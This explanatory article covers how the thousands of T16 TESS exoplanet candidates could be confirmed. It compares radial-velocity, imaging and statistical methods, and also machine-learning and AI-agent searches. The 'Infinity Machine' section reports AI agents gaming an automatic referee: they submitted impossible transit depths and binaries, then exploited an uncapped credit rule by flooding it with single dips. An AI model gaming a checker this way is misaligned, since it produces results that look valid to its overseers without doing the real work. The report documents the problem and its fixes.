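Roth and colleagues want an uncertainty no larger than a fifth of *K*, which is 19 metres per second here. For TIC 183374187, at magnitude 14.1, a 20-minute exposure gave an uncertainty of about 12 metres per second. The uncertainty falls with the square root of the light collected, so for another star:

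t = t₀ × (σ₀ ÷ σ)² × 10^(0.4(m − m₀))

Here *t₀*, *σ₀* and *m₀* are the exposure time, uncertainty and magnitude of TIC 183374187, and the other symbols are the same quantities for the new star. Accepting an uncertainty of 19 metres per second instead of 12 cuts the time to 41%. A star of magnitude 16 is 5.8 times fainter, so the exposure is 5.8 times as long. The exposure time is therefore 20 × 0.41 × 5.8, or 47 minutes (0.8 hours).

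The same formula gives these exposure times for other planets of Sun-like stars:

| Planet | Magnitude 14.1 | Magnitude 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter's mass, 3.5-day orbit | 4 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Jupiter's mass, 10-day orbit | 8 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Saturn's mass, 3.5-day orbit | 45 minutes | 4.3 hours |
| Ten Earth masses, 10-day orbit | 140 hours | 800 hours |

Ten Earth masses is about a thirty-second of Jupiter's mass, so the velocity change is 32 times smaller and the exposure has to be about 1,000 times longer. Even 800 hours might not be enough, because the uncertainty would have to be 0.6 metres per second, and Roth and colleagues note that it is hard to get below 1 with modern spectrographs.

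Astronomers can't detect a change from a single velocity measurement, so they have to split the observing time across multiple visits. They can measure *K* to the intended precision by spending half the time when the star's velocity should be highest and half when it should be lowest. Spreading the visits evenly around the orbit would take twice as long to reach the same precision.

These times are also optimistic. For TIC 183374187 b, the formula gives 13 minutes to measure *K* at five times its uncertainty. The team took seven exposures, more than two hours in total if each lasted 20 minutes, and measured *K* at only three times its uncertainty.

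### Two quick spectra

Ruling out a companion star takes much less telescope time than measuring a planet's mass. The lightest stars have about 80 times Jupiter's mass, and on a 10-day orbit one of them would change a Sun-like star's velocity by about 7 kilometres per second in each direction. Two measurements precise to 1 kilometre per second would easily reveal that change, and the formula gives an exposure time of one second for each at magnitude 16.

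Roth and colleagues calculate that the exposures for all 11,143 candidates with repeated transits would total about 11 hours. Their formula gives at most 6.3 hours, because no candidate is fainter than magnitude 16 and two exposures therefore take at most two seconds per star. The difference hardly matters, because both figures leave out the time needed to point the telescope, find the star and read out the detector, as Roth and colleagues acknowledge. The detector's noise would also probably swamp the light collected in a one-second exposure of a magnitude-16 star.

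The next table assumes a total time for each visit, including a longer exposure:

| Assumed time per visit | Two visits to all 11,143 stars | Eight-hour nights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1,860 hours | 230 |
| 10 minutes | 3,710 hours | 460 |
| 20 minutes | 7,430 hours | 930 |

At ten minutes per visit, the quick check would take more than a year of clear nights on one large telescope, over 300 times the published total. A dedicated programme could do this, but no large telescope is available for a year to check one list of candidates.

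*TOI-3664 b, TOI-4034 b & TOI-6564 b* (Battley, Lafarga and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of check on eight official TESS candidates. The team aimed to take one spectrum near each extreme of the expected velocity. Two stars' velocities changed by only 100 to 150 metres per second, in step with the transits, and both stars were found to have planets. Two other candidates were binaries and a third was probably one. Another star's velocity changed in the opposite direction to the one expected, which suggested a binary or an active star. The remaining two gave no clear answer, one because its spectral lines were too broad and the other because it was measured only once.

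A candidate that passes isn't necessarily a planet. A brown dwarf with 13 times Jupiter's mass on a 10-day orbit would change its star's velocity by only 1.2 kilometres per second each way, too little to detect reliably with two rough measurements. In a blend, a faint binary beside the bright star causes the dips, and the bright star may hardly move.

The surviving candidates therefore still need a proper mass measurement. Battley and colleagues measured the mass of TOI-3664 b to within a third using 20 exposures of 22.5 minutes on a 3.5-metre telescope, or seven and a half hours in total. At that rate, measuring all 2,300 likely planets on the T16 list, old and new, would take about 2,200 nights, or six years. Most of the T16 stars are fainter and would take longer, although a larger telescope would make up for some of that.

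### Which star dimmed?

The easiest next step is to look at the later TESS data, which Lastovka and colleagues used to reject most of the T16 candidates in one field. TESS is still collecting data and, according to *COUNTESS I*, is now in a third extended mission covering sectors 84 to 107.

Data from later sectors also help astronomers predict transit times more precisely. For TIC 183374187 b, the uncertainty in the transit time had grown to about eight hours by December 2026, so an observer could watch all night and miss the transit. Finding the transits again in a sector two years after the first would reduce the uncertainty in the period from 51 seconds to about three.

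Once the timing is good enough, a telescope on the ground can observe a transit in much sharper images than TESS can. Schulte, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Migration and Evolution of giant ExoPlanets (MEEP). III*, used 134 such observations from 54 telescopes to help confirm 29 giant planets. Even the coarsest images had pixels less than 3 arcseconds wide, compared with 21 for TESS, so the team could check whether the target or a neighbouring star had dimmed.

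They also compared transits in different colours. A planet is dark, so it blocks nearly the same fraction of its star's light at every wavelength. A blended binary usually has a different colour from the brighter star, so the depth of the dip varies with wavelength. If a red binary supplies 2% of the combined red light but only 0.5% of the blue, and loses half its light in an eclipse, the dip is 1% deep in red and 0.25% in blue, a difference no planet could produce.

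Many of these telescopes were less than half a metre across, and some belonged to amateurs. But all 29 stars were brighter than magnitude 12.8 in Gaia's band, and the faintest T16 stars are roughly 20 times fainter or more. Small telescopes would struggle to measure a 1% dip in stars that faint. They could still identify many false positives, because a neighbouring star has to lose a large share of its own light to cause a visible dip in the blended signal. At Schulte and colleagues' rate of four or five observations per planet, the whole list would need about 50,000 observations.

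Astronomers use high-resolution imaging to look for stars too close to the target for an ordinary telescope to separate. They either correct for atmospheric blurring as they observe (adaptive optics) or combine many very short exposures (speckle imaging). If they see no companion, they can calculate how bright an undetected one could be at each distance from the target. Schulte and colleagues found three companion stars this way in systems that also had real planets, so a companion doesn't automatically rule out a candidate.

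Imaging is less useful for distant stars. At the distance of TIC 183374187, two stars a tenth of an arcsecond apart are about 120 times as far from each other as the Earth is from the Sun. The stars in a triple system can be much closer together than that, and they would then look like a single star.

### What Gaia and PLATO can add

Gaia can separate many of the stars that TESS blends together. Its fourth data release became public on 2 December 2026, according to Observatoire de Paris' *Gaia DR4* (2026). The release covers 66 months of observations, up from 34 in the previous one, and is the first to include individual brightness readings for all the stars.

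ESA's advance description of the release, *Gaia DR4 content*, lists about 122 billion sets of brightness readings for 2.8 billion objects, an average of 44 each. A hot Jupiter that transits for three hours every 3.5 days would be in front of its star for only one or two of those. One or two sets of readings are weak evidence for a 1% dip, but they could be enough to catch a neighbouring star losing half its light. Gaia can also find some giant planets by itself. Sahlmann (2025) lists two transiting planets, Gaia-1b and Gaia-2b, found in its brightness data.

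The release should help more by exposing binaries. ESA lists 2,392,500 eclipsing binaries and 5.9 million objects whose data fit a two-body orbit. Astronomers can compare these with the T16 candidates and their neighbours without using telescope time. The release also has velocities from individual visits, about 22 each for some 312 million objects. These velocities are much less precise for faint stars, but a companion star can change a velocity by tens of kilometres per second.

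PLATO, the European planet-hunting telescope, could confirm or rule out some T16 candidates after its launch, due in early 2027 on an Ariane 6 rocket. Its main purpose is to find Earth-like planets around bright stars. It will watch one large field for a long time instead of scanning the whole sky, so it won't observe most of the candidates. In July 2026 the spacecraft passed its last major test, which checked that its electronics don't interfere with one another, according to ESA's *Plato's electronics ready for space* (2026).

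### Why statistics can't confirm most giants

Statistical validation does not require measuring a planet's mass. For TESS candidates, astronomers often use the program TRICERATOPS, which Steven Giacalone and Courtney Dressing developed to deal with the satellite's large pixels. *Assessing the Impact of High-Resolution Imaging on Statistical Validation* (Collier, Giacalone and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

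The program considers the target and every known nearby star that contributes light to the measurement. For each star it fits several explanations to the dip, including a planet, an eclipsing binary and a binary in the background. It then combines how well each explanation fits with how common such systems are:

probability of one explanation = (how common × how well it fits) ÷ (the same product summed over all explanations)

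The false-positive probability is the combined probability of every explanation except a planet transiting the target star. The program also reports how much of it comes from known neighbouring stars. Astronomers usually accept a candidate as a planet if the total is below 1.5% and the probability from neighbours is below 0.1%.

Statistical validation works best for small planets, because no star is that small. For a giant, the fit can't distinguish a planet from a small star or brown dwarf of the same size, so the result depends on how common each is. A 1.5% limit on the false-positive probability means the planet has to be 66 times as probable as all other explanations combined. About 0.39% of Sun-like stars have a hot Jupiter, so for one to pass, small stars and brown dwarfs on similar orbits would have to occur around fewer than one star in 17,000. Errors in these estimated rates could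 easily determine whether a giant passes.

Roth and colleagues warn that TRICERATOPS often gives large planets on short orbits a high false-positive probability for this reason, so it can wrongly flag real hot Jupiters as likely false positives. A low probability also doesn't prove that an object has a planet's mass.

Collier and colleagues ran TRICERATOPS on 443 official candidates and validated 64 new planets. The largest is 7.83 times as wide as Earth, compared with about 11 times for Jupiter. They also repeated the calculation without imaging to measure how much it helps. Of 68 validated planets that had images, 72% would have failed validation without that data. That included every planet smaller than 1.7 times Earth's width, but only a third of those larger than four times Earth's width.

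Even with excellent data, searches for small planets validate few of their new candidates. *COUNTESS I* searched 26,114 stars in the far north of TESS's sky, half of them with at least 22 sectors of data. It recovered 115 of 159 known candidates and found ten new ones, but validated only two of the ten, both sub-Neptunes. The T16 list has about 70 candidates of that size, so statistical validation could help with a few dozen at best. The thousands of giant candidates will need mass measurements.

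### How fast do astronomers confirm planets?

TESS passed 1,000 confirmed planets in October 2026, eight and a half years after launch, when IPAC added 70 in one week. The average since launch is about 120 a year. At that rate, confirming 1,600 new T16 planets would take about 13 years, even if astronomers confirmed no other TESS planets in that time.

Confirmations have sped up recently. Roth and colleagues counted 760 confirmed TESS planets on 12 March 2026, so the total grew by about 240 in seven months. But astronomers can raise the total quickly by validating planets in large batches without measuring their masses, and this doesn't help confirm giant planets.

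Hot Jupiters are a better comparison. Schulte and colleagues counted 669 in September 2026, from all telescopes over 30 years, which averages 22 a year. Battley and colleagues had counted more than 650 the previous November, so the rate doesn't seem to have risen much. Confirming 1,600 more would take about 70 years at this pace. A single planet can also take years to confirm. TOI-3664 b became an official candidate in June 2021, and its confirmation came out in 2026.

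Astronomers could make the list useful without confirming all of it. They could choose 200 candidates at random and follow each one until they knew what it was. This would show what share of the candidates are planets, which current estimates leave open. If the share were 20%, astronomers could measure it from this sample to within about six percentage points, at 95% confidence. The two quick spectra of each candidate would take 67 hours in total, at ten minutes per visit. Weighing 40 planets at seven and a half hours each would take another 300 hours, and ruling out blends would add to that. The work would take a few months on one telescope.

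Roth and colleagues instead recommend starting with the scientifically most interesting stars, such as M dwarfs and metal-poor stars. M dwarfs also have a practical advantage, because a star with half the Sun's mass moves 1.6 times as fast as the Sun would in response to the same planet at the same orbital period. At equal brightness, the measurement therefore takes about 40% of the exposure time.

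### The search of later TESS data

The list of candidates will probably grow faster than astronomers can check it. Roth and colleagues wrote in their April 2026 preprint that they were well into making light curves for TESS's second and third years and had begun searching them. They expect thousands more candidates.

The second year covers mostly northern sky, so nearly all of its candidates will be around stars that weren't in the first search. TESS returned to the southern sky in its third year, so many stars on the current list will have a second set of light curves made with the same methods. The team can use these to remove false alarms and measure periods much more precisely, but repeated dips won't rule out an eclipsing binary, which also dims at regular intervals.

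## How does this compare with other uses of AI to find planets?

Astronomers trained software to sort transit signals long before the T16 search, first with random forests and later with neural networks. In the autumn of 2026, several amateurs and independent researchers published searches in which a language model wrote the software, ran it and did the first checks.

### From random forests to neural networks

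The early classifiers for NASA's Kepler telescope worked much as T16's do. People reduced each signal to a list of measurements, and a random forest used the list to classify the signal. Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues (2025), in *ExoMiner++ on TESS with Transfer Learning from Kepler*, cite a random forest of this kind from 2015. They explain that its main weakness is that people design the measurements and the classifier separately, although each depends on the other.

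A neural network learns its own measurements from the data. A common type for light curves is the convolutional network, which slides a short row of weights along the readings and calculates:

output(i) = f( Σⱼ wⱼ x(i + j) + b )

Here *x* is the brightness, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and *f* a simple function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. With three weights of 1, −2 and 1, and *b* at zero, a dip with readings of 1.00, 0.99 and 1.00 gives an output of 0.02, while a steady decline of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98 gives zero. A network has many such rows of weights, and later layers combine their outputs to detect larger shapes, such as a flat-bottomed transit.

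Software sets the weights, starting from random values. It compares the network's answers with the correct labels, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this many times.

Christopher Shallue, an engineer at Google, and the astronomer Andrew Vanderburg applied this method to data from the Kepler telescope. Their network, published in 2018, took the folded light curve itself as input, both as a view of the whole orbit and as a close-up of the dip. According to Connecticut Public (2019), they first found a planet with it in 2017. That planet, Kepler-90 i, was the eighth that astronomers had found around its star.

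Researchers soon used classifiers to decide which candidates were planets, as well as to find candidates. In 2020, one team trained software on Kepler's confirmed planets and false positives, ran it on unconfirmed candidates, and accepted 50 as planets (Fortune, 2020). The next year, a team at NASA's Ames Research Center built a neural network called ExoMiner and used it to validate 370 Kepler planets, according to NASA.

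These systems sorted dips that other software had already found. In *Identifying Planetary Transit Candidates in TESS Full-Frame Image Light Curves*, Olmschenk, Ishitani Silva and colleagues (2021) instead gave their network the whole light curve, without folding it first, so the network searched for dips as well as sorting them.

### ExoMiner++

ExoMiner++ is the Ames team's network for TESS. It sorts signals that the official pipeline has found around stars that TESS measured every two minutes. It can't yet find signals itself, but NASA says the team is working on that.

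The network's inputs are similar to the page that a T16 vetter looked at. They include the folded light curve at two scales, the odd and even dips, any second eclipse, a search for regular waves, and an image of what changed during the transit. The network also receives the times when TESS reset its reaction wheels, and the properties of the star. Most of the plots and images have their own branch of the network, which condenses them into a few numbers. The last layers combine those numbers into a score. The odd and even dips share a branch, and the network subtracts one result from the other so that it can learn what difference in depth suggests a binary.

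The T16 team ran separate checks for most of these problems. A single network given all the evidence can weigh weak clues together. For example, a slight shift in position and a slight difference between alternate dips might each pass a separate test but be suspicious in combination. But astronomers find it harder to tell why the network rejected a signal, as Valizadegan and colleagues acknowledge.

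Good labels are scarce for TESS because many of its candidates have not been confirmed as planets or ruled out. The team therefore also trained on Kepler's more reliable labels, a technique called transfer learning.

ExoMiner++ classified 7,330 of 147,568 unlabelled signals (5%) as planet candidates. The pipeline often detects the same object several times, in different stretches of data, and Valizadegan and colleagues matched the 7,330 signals to 1,868 official candidates, 69 community candidates and 50 new ones. The fair comparison is between these 50 and T16's 10,502 new candidates. News coverage often reports the 7,330 signals as 7,000 new objects, and Wright (2026), in *Did Claude Help an Amateur Astronomer Discover a New Planet?*, calls them exoplanets.

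ExoMiner++ was mainly meant to check existing candidates rather than to find new ones. Of 2,506 official candidates that had not yet been confirmed or ruled out, the network kept 1,797 and rejected 709, or 28%. If most of those rejections are right, astronomers can set those objects aside and save a lot of telescope time. The T16 search, by contrast, gave them about 10,000 more objects to check.

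### RAVEN

RAVEN, from the University of Warwick, covers the whole process from finding the dips to statistical validation. It searched more than 2 million stars for planets with periods of half a day to 16 days, according to Universe Today. The light curves came from NASA's TESS-SPOC project.

The Warwick team trained RAVEN's classifiers on hundreds of thousands of simulated planets and other events that look like them. T16's two forests were trained on about 20,000 simulated examples in total, and none of the simulated binaries was blended with a brighter target star. A classifier can learn to recognise a kind of false positive only if its training examples include it, so RAVEN's larger training set should help most with the cases that T16 handles worst.

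The search produced 2,170 candidates, about half of them new, and validated 118 new planets. If each validated planet had a 1.5% chance of being false, the usual limit, about two of the 118 would not be planets. The real number also depends on whether the assumptions behind the probabilities are right.

Because software does every step, the team could also estimate how many planets the software misses, and from that how common planets are. The team found that 8% to 10% of Sun-like stars have a close-in planet, and that only 0.08% have one in the hot Neptune desert. Cui and colleagues' figure for hot Jupiters comes from the same project. The T16 list can't yet be used to calculate such numbers.

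### A transformer for unfolded light curves

A transformer is the type of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT, but it can process other sequences too. For each part of a light curve, it calculates how much attention to pay to every other part:

weight of part j for part i = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ ÷ √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ ÷ √d)

Here *q* and *k* are lists of *d* numbers that the network derives from each part, and their product is large when two parts match in a way that proved useful in training. Suppose a part containing a dip has a match score, after dividing by √*d*, of 3 with another dip and 0 with each of nine flat stretches. The other dip gets 69% of the weight. Unlike CETRA, the network can therefore connect two dips that are ten days apart without first trying thousands of periods. It can also flag a dip that matches no other.

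In *Single-Transit Parameter Estimation with Calibrated Uncertainties* (2026), Salinas, Brahm and colleagues retrained a transformer that Salinas and others introduced in *Exoplanet Transit Candidate Identification in TESS Full-Frame Images via a Transformer-Based Algorithm* (2025). They ran it on sectors 27 to 60, from TESS's third year onwards, and found 169 candidate systems that weren't on the official or community lists. Most of the candidate planets are around the size of Jupiter and orbit stars of magnitude 10 to 13.

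Unlike the T16 team, they counted only confirmed and known planets as positive examples and left out unconfirmed candidates. Stricter labels give the network fewer mislabeled examples to learn from, but also fewer examples overall.

A second, convolutional network then measured the depth, duration and time of each dip. It needs only one transit and its approximate time. On 120 confirmed planets, it got the transit time wrong by more than ten hours in 1% of cases, compared with 10% for a conventional fit, which sometimes fitted a starspot or another slow change instead of the transit. The network can measure 20,000 light curves in less than half a second.

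A tool like this could be useful for T16's 411 single dips, for which the catalogue gives only rough measurements. But Salinas and colleagues trained their network on simulated readings with random noise of up to 0.15%. The noise is more than twice that limit for TIC 183374187, the star that hosts T16's confirmed planet, and about nine times that limit for a magnitude-16 star. The network would probably need new training to be reliable on such faint stars.

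The 169 systems are also only candidates. One star, TIC 318706605, has two dips of about 0.2% that seem to come from different planets. A neighbour less than five arcseconds away is about a hundred times fainter, and it would produce a dip of the observed depth if it lost just under a quarter of its light. Salinas and colleagues consider this unlikely, because there are two separate signals and no sign of a second eclipse, but say only further observations can rule it out.

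### Breadth or certainty

| System | What it searched or sorted | Brightness | Candidates | New planets validated or confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T16 | 56.4 million stars | Down to magnitude 16 | 11,554 (10,502 new) | 1 |
| ExoMiner++ | 147,568 signals | Mostly brighter than 12 | 1,987 (50 new) | None reported |
| RAVEN | Over 2 million stars | Mostly brighter than 13.5 | 2,170 (about half new) | 118 |
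| Salinas and colleagues' transformer | Sectors 27 to 60 | Most candidates between 10 and 13 | 169 (all new) | None reported |

T16 searched about 28 times as many stars as RAVEN but found only about five times as many candidates. Most of the extra stars are faint, so only large planets with short periods can be detected around them.

The main difference is how much astronomers know about each object. By the best estimate, the T16 list contains about 2,300 planets, slightly more than RAVEN's list would contain if all its candidates were real, but nobody knows which of the T16 candidates they are. An astronomer who wants to study the atmosphere of one planet next year should choose from RAVEN's 118. Someone looking for a rare kind of system, such as a giant planet around an M dwarf, may have to search tens of millions of stars to find enough examples, and accept that most of the candidates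 will be something else.

Better software can improve this trade-off, but the data limit how much. RAVEN's stars are brighter, so their light curves contain more evidence for a classifier. For T16's faintest stars, a neural network couldn't separate two blended stars or detect a difference in depth smaller than the noise.

### Searches that language models write

The systems so far do a fixed job. An agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can read papers, write a program, run it, look at the results and revise it. It usually writes an ordinary search program and applies that, rather than judging millions of light curves one at a time. In the two searches that OpenAI described in November 2026, the AI turned basic methods for finding dips from published astronomy into working code, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *业余天文爱好者用AI“挖星* (2026).

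Five searches with agents became public in October and November 2026:

| Search | Stars | Result | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity Machine | About 17,000 | One candidate | Its developer, an automated referee and another agent |
| Kevin Bond | About 100,000 | Two signals singled out | A SETI Institute astronomer repeated the search |
| Ethan Byrd | About 19 million | 49 candidates | The strongest is with the TESS team for review |
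| Pavel Rabtsevich | About 126,000 | One candidate and a weaker second signal | Rabtsevich, using several AI tools |
| Wanderers | 1,998 | No candidates | Automatic tests and AI vetters |

None of them has produced a confirmed planet.

### Infinity Machine and its referee

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what can go wrong. Ganesan, an independent researcher, built a system in which agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 each work on a problem for up to about an hour and submit their results to an automatic scorer. For the planet search, the scorer remeasured every claimed transit in the raw data and compared it with catalogues of known objects. Ganesan also hid data from later TESS sectors from the agents, to test whether the claimed dips recurred on schedule.

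The agents' job was to submit claims that the referee would accept, and the first referee accepted far too much. Agents submitted "single transits" 500% to 1,200% deep, although a star can't lose more than 100% of its light. They also submitted sudden steps in brightness and about 90 eclipsing binaries. Ganesan added physical limits and other tests. An agent then noted that the new rules didn't cap the credit for single dips and pairs of dips, and submitted 240 singles and 39 pairs. It had written this plan in its notebook, so a person reading the notebook could have spotted the problem before seeing the scores.

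Ganesan rewrote the referee four times in all. Besides the two loopholes, manual checks found blends, binaries and wrong periods that the referee had accepted, and a bug that allowed it to accept signals visible in only one era of the TESS data.

The final version accepted 47 of 60 known TESS candidates, 30 of 49 known planets from full-frame images, and none of 80 random fake claims. With only 80 fakes, the true acceptance rate for random fakes could still be almost 4%, at 95% confidence. Random claims are also much easier to reject than those from an agent that has searched thousands of stars, because the agent submits the most planet-like signals it has found.

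One candidate survived, around G 249-11, a small red star 29 parsecs (95 light-years) away. The star seems to dim by 0.3% every 5.3 days, which would fit a planet 1.6 times as wide as Earth. Two sectors gave the period, and dips appeared at the predicted times in two later sectors that were not used to choose the star. Ganesan estimates about a 0.2% chance that noise would produce a match this good. That is reasonable evidence for a repeating signal, but Ganesan notes that a faint neighbour or a pair of eclipsing stars orbiting the target could also cause it. No outside astronomer has reported checking the signal.

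The whole planet search cost about $58 in model use, or a third of a cent per star. Most of the money pays for writing and improving the program. Once a program works, running it on more stars takes computing time but few additional calls to the language model, so it would be misleading to apply the same rate to the T16 stars, which would give about $190,000. This is also how a single amateur could search 19 million stars.

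### Three amateurs

Two of the amateurs appear in OpenAI's *Searching for distant planets with Astra*, published on 24 November 2026. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the results, and one of the two amateurs, Kevin Bond, is an engineer there.

Bond used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a program to search old Kepler data. 凤凰网 reports that one agent looked for suspicious dips and a second examined them more closely. Faisal (2026), in *Two Amateur Astronomers Used OpenAI's Codex and Astra*, says the program flagged more than 200 signals, including 10 from planets that were already confirmed. This shows that the program can find real planets, but we would need to know how many confirmed planets were in the data to tell how many it misses.

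Bond singled out two stars that weren't on Kepler's own list of candidates. One is half as wide as the Sun and dims every 13.8 days, as it would if a planet 2.4 times as wide as Earth crossed it. Vishal Gajjar of the SETI Institute ran his own search of the same data and found the same two signals. His result makes it unlikely that a mistake in Bond's software produced them. It doesn't make a planet much more likely than an eclipsing binary, since both searches would also detect a binary.

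Ethan Byrd, who runs an email infrastructure company, used OpenAI's Astra model to search about 19 million stars, mostly in TESS data. Astra reviewed published methods, wrote the software and did the first checks. The search produced 49 candidates. Byrd has sent one to the TESS team and is preparing to send two more.

Byrd's 49 candidates are surprisingly few. At T16's rate of one new candidate per 5,400 stars, a search of 19 million stars would produce about 3,500. Byrd's search may have been much stricter or much less sensitive, or he may have listed only the best signals. Faisal reports that Byrd plans to publish a paper and the data, which should make the reason clear. A strict search would be welcome, because 49 good candidates are easier to follow up than 3,500 doubtful ones.

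Pavel Rabtsevich, a product manager in Spain with no training in astronomy, searched a recent batch of TESS data with Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), Codex and a third AI tool. Wright reports that the search and the tests took about two weeks. The search led him to TIC 4206066, a star 116 light-years away and a little smaller than the Sun, which seems to dim every 3.18 days. The dip would fit a planet about 1.4 times as wide as Earth.

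Rabtsevich ran 74 tests to try to disprove the planet. In the most persuasive one, he gave Claude Code the data from two of three observing periods and asked it to predict the dips in the third. The predictions were right whichever period he left out. At his request, the TESS team then agreed to observe the star every two minutes from 31 October to 26 November 2026, and he published the expected transit times in advance.

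Publishing a prediction is good practice because nobody can adjust it afterwards. If the dips occur when predicted, they are very unlikely to be noise, though they could still come from an eclipsing binary. Measuring the mass would be difficult because a planet of this size with three times Earth's mass would change the star's velocity by only about 1.3 metres per second, close to the limit of the best spectrographs.

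### Wanderers

The Wanderers project wants volunteers to lend their own AI agents to a shared search of TESS data. It hasn't opened to volunteers yet, but it published the results of a pilot in November 2026. The pilot covered 1,998 stars in the northern sky and found 23 strong repeating signals, all of which the team ruled out:

- 17 were pulsating stars
- three were faults in the data
- one was an eclipsing binary
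- one had dips that didn't match each other
- one came from a neighbouring star

The team also ruled out all 301 single dips. Many appeared in several stars at the same moment, which suggested that the spacecraft had caused them. Others came from giant stars, where a planet's dip would be too small to see. AI vetters noticed several of these problems, and the team turned each one into an automatic test. The team then checked that the tests didn't reject known planets.

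Finding nothing among 1,998 stars is no surprise. Earlier searches found one candidate per 2,400 to 5,000 stars, and at those rates even a perfect search of this size would find nothing 43% to 67% of the time.

The most useful part of the pilot was a blind test of the vetting. After fixing the scoring rules and sealing the answers, the team gave AI agents 100 TESS signals whose nature astronomers already knew. LEO-Vetter, the program that Lastovka and colleagues used on the T16 candidates, got 80% right. Three AI models, each working alone, got 83% to 86%, which fell short of the target the team had set in advance. When two models judged each signal and a stronger one settled disagreements, they got 93%.

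With 100 signals, each score is uncertain by about 5 to 8 percentage points, so the single models may be no better than LEO-Vetter. The 93% looks like a real improvement, but the team added that arrangement as an extra experiment and says the result must still be confirmed on new signals.

### Could agents have vetted the T16 signals?

Each of T16's forest classifiers does one narrow task very quickly and always gives the same answer for the same measurements. An agent can build a search from a plain-language description and investigate an odd signal in ways nobody planned, but two runs may reach different conclusions. The T16 team needed the classifiers' speed for the first round of sorting. An agent could have helped most in the last step, when people looked at about 50,000 pages of plots.

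If 2,500 of those 50,000 signals were planets, and the Wanderers arrangement judged both planets and false signals with 93% accuracy, it would accept about 2,325 planets and 3,325 false signals. About 41% of its list would be real, which is about twice the best estimate for the T16 list. This assumes that T16's signals are as easy to judge as the 100 in the test, but many are probably harder because they come from faint stars and a single sector of data.

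Agents will also make the shortage of follow-up observations worse if people use them mainly to find more candidates. Kevin Hardegree-Ullman of the NASA Exoplanet Science Institute told Wright that the number of candidates and the shortage of telescope time already make confirmation difficult. He expects AI tools to help with searches and basic vetting, but not necessarily with confirming planets.

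AI agents might be better used to shorten the existing lists of candidates. T16's candidates and the TESS data from later years are both public. An agent could vet each candidate again with the new data and write down its reasons for a person to check. Lastovka and colleagues have already done something similar for 263 candidates with conventional software, which leaves about 11,300.
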